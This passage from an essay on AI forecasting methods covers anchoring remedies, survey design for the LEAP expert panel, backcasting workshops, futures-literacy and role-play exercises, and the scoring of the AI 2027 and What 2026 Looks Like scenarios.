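A question writer can calculate a no-change forecast and one or more trend extrapolations, show them to forecasters, and ask them to explain any departure. Most individuals in the 2022 tournament could have benefited from this, because they did no better than either kind of forecast. Theocharis and Harvey list taking advice among the techniques that helped in earlier experiments on other topics, but warn that most such techniques require a lot of time, money or effort.

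A mechanical forecast can also show where people disagree with a trend. LEAP's median expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, while *Introducing LEAP* gives a trend extrapolation of 6.8%. Anyone who expects 2% should be able to explain why growth would be 4.8 points below the trend.

Some prediction markets already show traders the growth rates that answers imply. Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* lists the doubling times that match its answers. The horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, so reaching eight hours meant doubling about every seven months, and reaching 12 hours meant doubling every 5.3 months. A trader who chose eight hours could see that this required no acceleration over the long-run trend.

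In another market, Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, traders forecast the pace directly. At one point its prices implied a median between 3.5 and 4 months. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The match is encouraging, but this is only one question, and no comparison group forecast the level instead of the pace.

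The choice of trend can itself anchor people. A designer who supplies only the fastest recent trend will probably get higher forecasts than one who supplies only the long-run trend. Showing several trends, with the dates each one covers, makes that choice visible.

### Arguing against the first answer

One technique is to give an answer, assume it is wrong, think of reasons why, and then answer again. Thomas Mussweiler and colleagues tested a version of it on car experts in Germany, who valued a used car after hearing a high or a low price. Experts who also had to say why that price might be wrong were much less influenced by it.

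Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig asked people to estimate the dates of historical events, then to assume they had been wrong and estimate again. The average of the two answers was usually closer to the truth than the first, and asking people to assume they were wrong helped more than just repeating the question. Designers of AI forecasting questions should ask why progress might be faster than the forecaster first estimated and why it might be slower. Someone who has to explain only why it might be faster will probably forecast faster progress, even if their first estimate was already too fast. A few reasons are enough, and people who struggle to fill a long list may conclude that they were right the first time.

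*The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) gives AI forecasters a prompt with instructions that might reduce anchoring. The model must describe how the answer could turn out to be yes or no, and explain why its forecast is neither higher nor lower. The prompt also includes the advice that good forecasters put "extra weight on the status quo outcome" because the world usually changes slowly. That advice is sensible for many political questions, but on a fast-moving benchmark it could anchor the forecast to the present.

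Language models are easy to test with different prompts, but suggesting a forecasting technique in the prompt does not always make them more accurate. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) compared three prompts on six models: the original, one with an instruction to consider the relevant literature as a structured reference class, and one with an instruction to consider a mixture of scenarios. Neither new prompt produced consistently more accurate forecasts than the original. The models may already have been using these techniques without being told to, so the result does not show that the techniques would fail with people.

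### Asking for both a probability and a date

AI Impacts asked some researchers for a date when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive and others for the probability that it would arrive by a given date. This difference in format shifted the forecasts by many years. Each respondent saw only one form of the question, so none of them could find out whether their own answers would conflict.

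A reconciling survey would ask each person for both forms, show them any conflict, and ask which answer they want to change. LEAP's questions about the 80% time horizon show how this could work. The median expert's forecast for the end of 2026 implied one doubling about every 7.1 months. Starting from the 1.5 hours that the Forecasting Research Institute gave panellists in April 2026, the time needed to reach eight hours at that pace is:

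7.1 × log₂(8 / 1.5) ≈ 17 months

This leads to September 2027 for eight hours, but the median expert gave 2030. The two medians may have come from different people, and an expert could have a good reason to expect a slowdown. Reconciliation would mean asking each expert to give that reason.

Panellists should give both answers before they see the implied date, or that date will become another anchor. Using both forms also roughly doubles the number of questions. AI surveys have tested many times how the two forms affect answers, but there is little evidence on whether reconciling the answers improves accuracy.

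The units of an answer can matter even more than its form. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100. People who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5%. People who answered with odds of "1 in X", and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, gave a median of 1 in 15 million. The examples probably pulled their answers towards the low probabilities of rare events, although examples can also help people think about very small probabilities.

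### Questions that assume a scenario

In a conditional question, researchers describe a scenario and ask for a forecast that assumes it happens. Someone who doubts that AI will improve quickly can then say what would follow if it did. Researchers can also ask how likely the scenario is, which separates two judgements that a single forecast would combine.

Researchers have used conditional questions on AI forecasts several times. In its pilot study on faster AI progress, METR (2025) found that people would raise their forecasts if AI succeeded at month-long research projects, but would change them much less if it beat humans on RE-Bench's day-long tasks, because many already expected models to reach the top of that benchmark by 2027. Forecasters will barely change their answers in response to a condition they already expect to be met, so designers should test possible conditions on a few people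 first.

These studies show what changes people's minds, but they don't show whether conditional forecasts are more accurate. If the condition never comes true, nobody can score the forecast. People may also read more into a condition than the researchers intended, such as when experts in the biological study had to imagine a milestone arriving years earlier than they expected. A detailed scenario can also seem more likely just because people have pictured it. It is therefore safer to collect the ordinary forecast first.

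Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions for a different reason. By comparing forecasts of an event with and without a particular policy, an official could see whether the policy would change the chance of that event. A single forecast, such as a 20% chance, doesn't provide that information.

### Revising answers in a group

The IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", adds a discussion to the anonymous rounds of the Delphi method. Each person studies the question and privately gives a lowest value, a highest value, a best guess and a level of confidence. A facilitator shows everyone the answers, and the group discusses the evidence and what the question means. Each person then privately gives a second estimate, and the organisers average the second estimates without asking for consensus. Its developers tested the protocol on geopolitical questions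 in the research programme that produced the superforecasters, and found that second estimates were generally better than first ones.

Other evidence is less encouraging. Eight weeks of discussion hardly changed forecasters' views about AI risk, and the 2022 tournament's combined forecasts were no more accurate than trend extrapolation.

Averaging cannot remove an error that everyone shares. For the average of *n* people whose individual errors are independent:

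expected squared error = (shared error)² + (individual spread)² / *n*

Suppose a group's forecasts of a time horizon are two hours too low on average, with a standard deviation of three hours between individuals. One person's expected squared error is 4 + 9 = 13. For the average of 25 people it is 4 + 0.36 = 4.36, and adding more people can't bring it below 4. If the shared error comes from a figure in the question, correcting the figure will help more than recruiting a larger panel. Sarma and colleagues suggest including people from other fields, such as historians of technology, who might challenge assumptions that the usual forecasters share.

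The group's first median can also anchor its second. Organisers could reduce this by sharing the reasons first and the numbers later, though this would add another round.

### LEAP's scenario question

None of these techniques will help if readers and forecasters have different questions in mind. In 2025 LEAP described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. The institute that runs LEAP first announced that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one a 28% chance. But LEAP had asked what percentage of its panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened.

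A share of votes is not a probability. Suppose a panellist sees a 20% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid". If it does not, she expects 15% to choose it anyway. Her average expectation is:

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 15% = 30%

The forecaster gives rapid progress a 20% chance, but her best answer is 30% if LEAP scores her by squared error, or 15%, the result she thinks most likely, if it scores her by absolute error.

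Readers pointed out the problem, and the institute corrected both the report and the announcement. The current version of *Introducing LEAP* states that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. The correction could not show how panellists had understood the question, and one later said that he had misread it.

The institute had good reason to ask about votes, because no official statistic will record whether progress was "rapid", whereas researchers can score forecasts against the panel's later judgement. But this format also requires forecasters to predict a group's opinion, which experts may be bad at. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), 269 AI researchers guessed their colleagues' median probability that an AI with subjective experience would exist by 2034. The median guess was 50%, but the actual median was 25%.

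A clearer survey would ask experts for the probability of each scenario and, separately, for the expected share of votes. The researchers could score only the second answer, but readers would learn from the first answer what the experts believed.

Readers also objected that the scenarios could anchor people. Even in the slow scenario, AI could do about half of freelance software jobs that take around eight hours, and panellists could not choose a scenario with less progress. One of the report's authors replied that the question asked only for the best match, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Both points could be right, since people disagree about what AI can do now. A survey could test for anchoring by giving half the panel a fourth scenario with almost no progress.

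### One question redesigned

LEAP's question about the 80% time horizon is a good candidate for redesign. In outline, panellists learned that the longest horizon was 1.5 hours, then forecast the longest horizon by the end of 2026 and the date of the first eight-hour horizon. A version that uses the techniques above could run as follows:

1. This graph shows the 80% time horizon of each record-setting model since 2019, by release date, on a logarithmic scale. The bars show METR's uncertainty.
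2. What will be the longest 80% horizon for any model released by the end of 2028? Give the highest plausible value, the lowest, your median, and then your quartiles.
3. Now give your median for the end of 2026, mid-2027, the end of 2027 and mid-2028.
4. Suppose your 2028 median proves much too low. What is the most likely reason? What if it proves much too high? Change any answer you wish.
5. This table shows what some simple rules would forecast. Change any answer you wish, and explain any large difference from all of them.
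6. When will the horizon first have a 50% chance of having reached eight hours? We will show you the date your earlier answers imply. If the two conflict, change whichever you trust less.

For step 5, the designer could use the long-run doubling time of about seven months and METR's two faster estimates for the period since 2024, which are 109 days with its old set of tasks and 89 days with its new one. These figures are for the 50% horizon, but METR has found very similar trends at 80%. The table starts from a horizon of 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026.

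| Rule | End of 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Doubling every seven months | 3.4 hours | 11 hours |
| Doubling every 109 days | 7.6 hours | 77 hours |
| Doubling every 89 days | 11 hours | 188 hours |

If the experts had seen the table, those who had not thought about the faster trends might have raised their forecasts, and those who expected a slowdown could have kept theirs and explained why.

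Every number in the table depends on the starting figure. During the survey, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos, and starting from that would roughly double every number. The designer should therefore date each figure by the model's release and tell panellists about important results that appear during the survey.

Long horizons are also hard to measure. The task set METR introduced in January 2026 had 31 tasks of at least eight hours, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated how long the rest would take. The question needs a rule for what happens if METR changes its tasks again or stops publishing comparable figures. Otherwise, a low forecast might reflect only doubt that anyone will be able to measure a 77-hour horizon.

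The redesign would also take much longer to answer. LEAP's median expert spends about eight minutes on each question. If the new version took 24 minutes, a monthly survey could include only one or two. The furthest-first order would probably not improve the forecast for the end of 2026 either, since it did not improve forecasts for the nearest day in the experiments.

The institute could test the redesign by giving the original question to a random half of its panel. Even if the new version only pushed forecasts upwards, it would score better if AI then advanced quickly. A fair trial would therefore need many questions, including some about quantities that are falling or barely changing.

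## Methods that start from an imagined future

Even the redesigned question would begin with a graph of past results, whereas in other methods people begin with an imagined future or act as if they already lived in one. Their developers mostly want to widen what people can imagine and care less about accurate forecasts. Some scenario writers want both, and two of their scenarios about AI are now old enough to score against what happened.

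### Backcasting

The energy researcher John Robinson introduced the term "backcasting" in 1982, after years of badly wrong energy forecasts. He proposed choosing a desirable future and working out how society could get there, instead of asking how much energy people would probably use. People first pick a date far enough away that today's arrangements need not still hold. They describe the world at that date, ask what would have to happen shortly before it, and repeat the question until they reach the present. Current trends do not limit how they describe that future world, but their idea of what is desirable can still come from the present.

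*Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop that used backcasting to explore openness, meaning how far developers share a model's code, data and other components. Seventy-five people registered, more than half of them academics. Participants worked in the same groups of seven to nine for three sessions. In the first, the organisers asked them to imagine the world they wanted to live in ten years later, then reason back to the kinds of openness and governance that could produce it. In the second, they turned their visions into actions, and in the third, they listed questions for researchers.

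The groups broadly agreed on a world of shared prosperity in which people treat AI as a common resource. Disagreements emerged once they worked backwards from that world to the steps needed to reach it. Some proposals would legally force companies to open their models, while others would limit openness where it could cause harm.

It is less clear that the method helped participants think beyond the present. The published vision describes who should control AI in much more detail than what AI will be able to do. Many of the proposed steps, such as public computing facilities and standards for releasing models, respond to existing complaints about AI companies. That is reasonable, since the participants wanted steps they could take now. But no comparison group worked forwards from the present, so we can't tell whether starting from the future changed the participants' ideas.

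The psychology paper *Backward Planning* (2016), by Jessica Wiese, Roger Buehler and Dale Griffin, reports controlled experiments on a related technique. Participants planned a task of their own, starting either from the finished task or from the first step. Those who planned backwards predicted later, less over-optimistic finishing times, and they seemed to notice more obstacles. The technique therefore helps with the planning fallacy, but it might worsen present-anchoring, because a forecaster who notices more obstacles to an AI milestone will probably give a later date.

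A backcast is also easy to mistake for a forecast. In 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the US and China agree to slow AI development. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) explain that Plan A is a proposal, not a prediction. If the two countries never reach such an agreement, Plan A will have failed to persuade them, but it will not have been a bad forecast.

### Making assumptions visible

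Riel Miller, an economist who led UNESCO's work on foresight, developed futures literacy laboratories to make people notice the assumptions they use when thinking about the future. A laboratory usually has three phases. Participants first describe the future they consider most likely and, separately, the one they hope for. Facilitators then give them an unfamiliar future, chosen to be neither likely nor desirable, and ask them to describe ordinary life in it. Finally, participants compare the descriptions, state what they had taken for granted in the first phase, and write new questions about the present.

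A group discussing AI might find that both its likely future and its hoped-for future contain one person giving instructions to one assistant. The unfamiliar future could then be one where AI systems mostly deal with each other. Participants don't have to believe in that future to notice that they had ruled it out without thinking.

Asking separately about likely and hoped-for futures also avoids a problem with the Australian and Japanese workshops, where nobody could tell wishes from expectations. However, Miller wants people to become better at using ideas about the future, and a laboratory can meet that goal without improving their forecasts.

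The Future Archeologies Canvas is a large worksheet that takes a group through similar steps in 90 to 120 minutes. Participants start with a sealed bag that supposedly comes from an unknown future. They feel the object inside, then sketch and describe it without guessing what it is. Next they cross the Line of Speculation, which divides the worksheet into the present and the imagined future. On the future side, they decide what the object could be and invent the world it came from, a person who lives there, and a day in that person's life. They develop one technology that the person uses, then cross back to discuss its consequences.

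The bag makes it harder to start from a familiar example, because participants know the object's weight and shape but not its purpose. They still have to invent a purpose from what they already know.

The canvas's designers held two workshops, the first using a version without the line. In that workshop, 13 people at an urban festival spent four hours imagining the future of an abandoned laboratory. The designers then added the line and tried the canvas for 90 minutes with 21 people, many of them foresight experts, at a conference about future technologies. The participants, topic and time available also differed between the workshops, so comparing them can't show what the line contributed.

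Conversation sometimes stalled in the later steps. The designers took this as a sign that participants had reached the limits of what they could imagine, though people also fall silent when they are tired or confused. The designers also thought the scenarios expressed hidden fears and wishes more than unthinkable futures. They relied on observation and feedback, did not score the ideas for novelty, and had no comparison group.

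People who put today's technology aside may also fall back on older ideas. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* points out that familiar stories that predate recent advances in AI guide our imagination when we look further ahead. A vision of robot servants or a machine uprising could differ greatly from current AI without being original.

### Role-play games

In a role-play game about AI, each player acts for a government, company or other organisation as the technology advances. In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020) describe early versions of one such game, later called Intelligence Rising, which they had tested at more than 30 events. A game has four to eight turns, each covering one or two years. Players negotiate and then choose secret and public actions, such as starting a research project, taxing a company or stealing a rival's technology.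 A facilitator decides what happens, sometimes using random numbers, and describes the new state of the world. Afterwards, the players discuss what surprised them and which of the facilitator's decisions they disagreed with.

Players should act realistically, but about one in ten of their actions should be one they consider only 10% likely. Without that rule, everyone might choose the most likely action every time, and the game would have no surprises. One game ended in 2035 with 17.1% unemployment, a mostly contented population living on a universal basic income, and a Chinese city on Mars about to receive its first 10,000 residents.

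A game's design can build present-day assumptions into its imagined future. In the more structured version, the roles are the governments of the US and China and the technology companies Alphabet and Tencent. OpenAI, which would release ChatGPT less than three years later, has no role, and Anthropic did not yet exist. Players also choose their research from a fixed tree of technologies, so they can't discover one that the designers left out. In the looser version, they can try anything, but the outcome depends on what the facilitator finds believable.

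Role-play has better evidence than most of these methods, though not for AI. Avin and colleagues cite tests in which people predicted decisions in real conflicts. In Green and Armstrong's *Role Thinking* (2011), experts who tried to imagine themselves in each side's position were right 31% of the time, compared with 28% for guessing. When groups acted out the roles and negotiated, their decisions matched the real ones 60% of the time. Acting out the conflict probably helped because it is hard for one person to work out how several people will react to each other.

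Those tests used conflicts whose outcomes the researchers knew, with a short list of possible decisions. Nobody has such a list for AI in 2035. A game might show how governments would react to an AI that can run a company, but it can't show when somebody will build one, because the designers or the facilitator choose when that happens in the game. Playing a role can also bias the player. Avin and colleagues describe an experiment in which people with the same data made different forecasts depending on the role they had to play.

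*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on facilitators' experience of running 43 games over four years. In the games, international agreements often emerged but proved fragile, cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises changed the course of events. Facilitators help decide what happens in every game, so these patterns could partly reflect what they already expected.

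### Writing a detailed scenario

Scenario writers describe a whole sequence of events, usually working forwards. Kokotajlo used this method for his 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* and for *AI 2027*. In Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), he explains that he starts from the present, makes his best guess about the next year, and uses that guess as the starting point for the year after. By the fourth year, the writer is extending an imagined world that already contains three years of change. Early errors can build up, as in the graph experiments.

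Kokotajlo thinks writing out a possibility can make it seem more plausible, if each step turns out to make sense, or less plausible, if the writer can't fix the holes in the plot. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), for example, Lifland says the *AI 2027* team tried to write a good ending in which people slowed AI down long enough to make it safe even if that proved difficult, but could not find political assumptions that seemed realistic. The good ending they published has a slowdown of only a few months and relies on luck.

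Every added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true. If a scenario contains 20 independent claims and each has an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is:

0.8²⁰ ≈ 1%

The writer should still expect to get 16 of the 20 claims right. It therefore makes sense to score each claim in a scenario separately, and one wrong detail is no reason to reject the whole scenario.

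Always choosing the most likely event also leaves out surprises. In Lifland's example, something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who picks the most likely outcome every month will never include such an event, but the chance of at least one in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or 52%. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably contained too few surprises.

A finished scenario can also become an anchor. When the team began writing AI 2027, Kokotajlo's median for AI that could automate all human work was around 2027. His median had moved later by the time they published, but they made few changes because, according to Lifland, changing the dates would have taken a great deal of work. The whole team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years, but a reader who took the title as Kokotajlo's median would have had an out-of-date forecast.

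### Scoring *AI 2027*

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) converted each numerical prediction into a pace. A pace of 1 means that events moved as fast as the scenario predicted, and 0.5 means half as fast. The overall pace for 2025 was about 0.65. In July 2026, after a preliminary analysis of newer data, they raised it to about 0.75. These figures measure speed, not the share of predictions that came true.

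| Prediction | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| First AI company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | by October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over US rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The overall figure depends on how one averages. Counting every numerical prediction equally gives a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. Lifland and Kokotajlo instead gave each category equal weight. A footnote to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* explains that seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they consider less informative than direct measures of ability.

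The result for time horizons also depends on which prediction one scores. The 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the team's model that matched the scenario's dates. It grew at 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the team's published graph, which was drawn in error. Readers in 2025 saw that graph, so scoring its curve is a fair test of what the team told the public, though scoring the corrected run is a better test of their reasoning.

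Events fell behind the scenario in another category, how much AI speeds up AI research. This was mainly because the team later decided that it had overestimated the speed-up in early 2025, which was the scenario's starting point.

*AI 2027* predicted too much change, while most forecasters on the LEAP panel predicted too little. If we use the outcome in place of the best available forecast, a pace of 0.65 gives a *k* of about 1.5, and a pace of 0.75 gives about 1.3. But *AI 2027* came close on revenue, which most respondents to the AI Digest survey badly underestimated.

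Lifland and Kokotajlo also use the pace to adjust the scenario's dates. During 2027 in the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The same arithmetic at 75% gives roughly August 2027 to the end of 2028. The adjustment assumes that the speed of later, much stranger stages can be predicted from a year of slower progress. The group has since changed its forecasts in response to newer evidence.

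The team graded its own predictions, so it had an interest in the result, but it published the predictions and its verdicts in a spreadsheet. It judged most of the scenario's descriptive predictions to be on pace, though some were easy to get right. Lifland and Kokotajlo admit that one long passage about how companies train AI was already true when they published it.

### Scoring *What 2026 Looks Like*

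Kokotajlo wrote his earlier scenario more than a year before ChatGPT was released. *Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far* (2025) grades each of 35 predictions about 2022 to 2024 from that scenario.

| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

More than half of the predictions were fully right, though accuracy was lower for later years. The grader spent only about an hour on the verdicts and relied mostly on intuition. The grader considered the prediction that companies would not train substantially bigger models in 2024 among the most impressive, but Asterisk's interviewer counted it as a miss, and Kokotajlo agreed with her.

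The technical predictions were generally more accurate than those about society. Kokotajlo foresaw chatbots, models that write notes to themselves before answering, and groups of AI agents that check each other's work. He says he reached these predictions by asking what the obvious next step was for existing technology. He expected some events too late. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes that an AI first beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2022, not in 2025 as he predicted, and that the US restricted chip exports to China about a year and a half earlier than he expected.

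He also predicted a flood of AI propaganda and an internet split into separate systems for different political groups, neither of which happened on the scale he described. He explains that many technology companies in 2021 seemed to favour the left when they moderated content, and that he expected this to continue and provoke a reaction. Instead, some companies became more neutral and others changed sides. He had projected the politics of his own time too far into the future, much as the energy forecasters of the 1960s did with growth in demand.

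Some technical details were dated too. In 2021, game-playing systems were among AI's most famous successes, and Kokotajlo expected companies to build agents by training language models on games. Companies instead trained them on mathematics, coding and web research.

Nardo sees the same difference between technical and political forecasts in *AI 2027*. The scenario had China bringing its AI laboratories together by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete. Nardo thinks this is because forecasters can extend a graph of AI's abilities but have no similar graph for how a government will respond. If so, the technical forecasts may have succeeded more because of the trends than because of the storytelling. Testing this would require comparing the scenario with forecasts that the same person made from the same trends without writing a story.

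### What counts as success

One of the most original predictions in Kokotajlo's essay, that the internet would divide into separate political systems, was wrong. His less surprising prediction, that AI assistants would arrive in 2026, was right according to both him and Asterisk's interviewer. Researchers who scored the predictions only by how much they differed from the world of 2021 would have rated the wrong one higher.

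Organisers therefore need to decide what a method is for before they judge it. A company planning for emergencies may want unusual scenarios, most of which will never happen. A government choosing between policies may care more about exposing disagreements, as the openness workshop did. A forecaster needs accurate probabilities, and a new idea helps only if she can judge how likely it is. After a workshop, someone who had never considered AI that negotiates with other AI might raise their estimate of its probability from zero to 5%. Their forecast would be more accurate if the right figure is 10%, but less accurate if it is 0.1%.

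### Imagining an event makes it seem likelier

Many experiments suggest that people who imagine an event overestimate its chances. John Carroll (1978) asked people to imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning the 1976 US presidential election. Each group then thought the candidate it had imagined winning was more likely to win than the other group did. Imagining a result is not evidence for it, so the exercise gave the groups no good reason to differ.

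Detail can have a similar effect. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman described asking two groups of professional forecasters about the coming year. The first group gave an average probability of 0.14% that the US and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. The second gave an average of 0.47% that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The second scenario includes the first, so it can't be more likely. The invasion gave forecasters a reason for the break in relations, which made the story easier to believe.

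Experienced forecasters can make this mistake about a whole set of scenarios. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock had experts work through detailed scenarios for Canada's future. They raised the probabilities of so many scenarios that the total came to well over 100%. The more open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, did this most.

The effect depends on how easy the event is to imagine. Steven Sherman and colleagues (1985) told students about an invented disease. Students who imagined having common symptoms, such as headaches, thought they were more likely to catch it. Those who tried to imagine vague symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to. Someone who tries and fails to picture an economy run by AI might likewise conclude that it will never happen.

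*AI 2027* is vivid by design. The blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the drafts, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that going month by month was meant to make its ending "feel earned". Lifland told AXRP that a scenario feels "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument. But an equally vivid story about AI progress stopping in 2027 would presumably push readers toward the opposite view, so the push has no connection with which story is true. That remains a problem even if, as defenders could argue, people who are anchored on the present need a push.

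Considering alternatives can reduce the problem. Edward Hirt and Keith Markman (1995) found that people who explained one possible outcome gave less biased forecasts if they also explained a different one. The two endings of *AI 2027* may therefore help readers judge whether AI will escape human control, but they help less with dates, because both follow the same story until a decision in 2027 about whether to slow down. A second scenario with much slower progress would be a better check on dates, and readers could give their own probabilities before reading either scenario.

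Researchers have rarely tested these methods against a control group, and none of the AI exercises described here had one. According to the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the organisers of the game *Intelligence Rising* survey players before and after they play. These surveys can show that players changed their minds, but several hours of ordinary discussion about AI might have changed them just as much.
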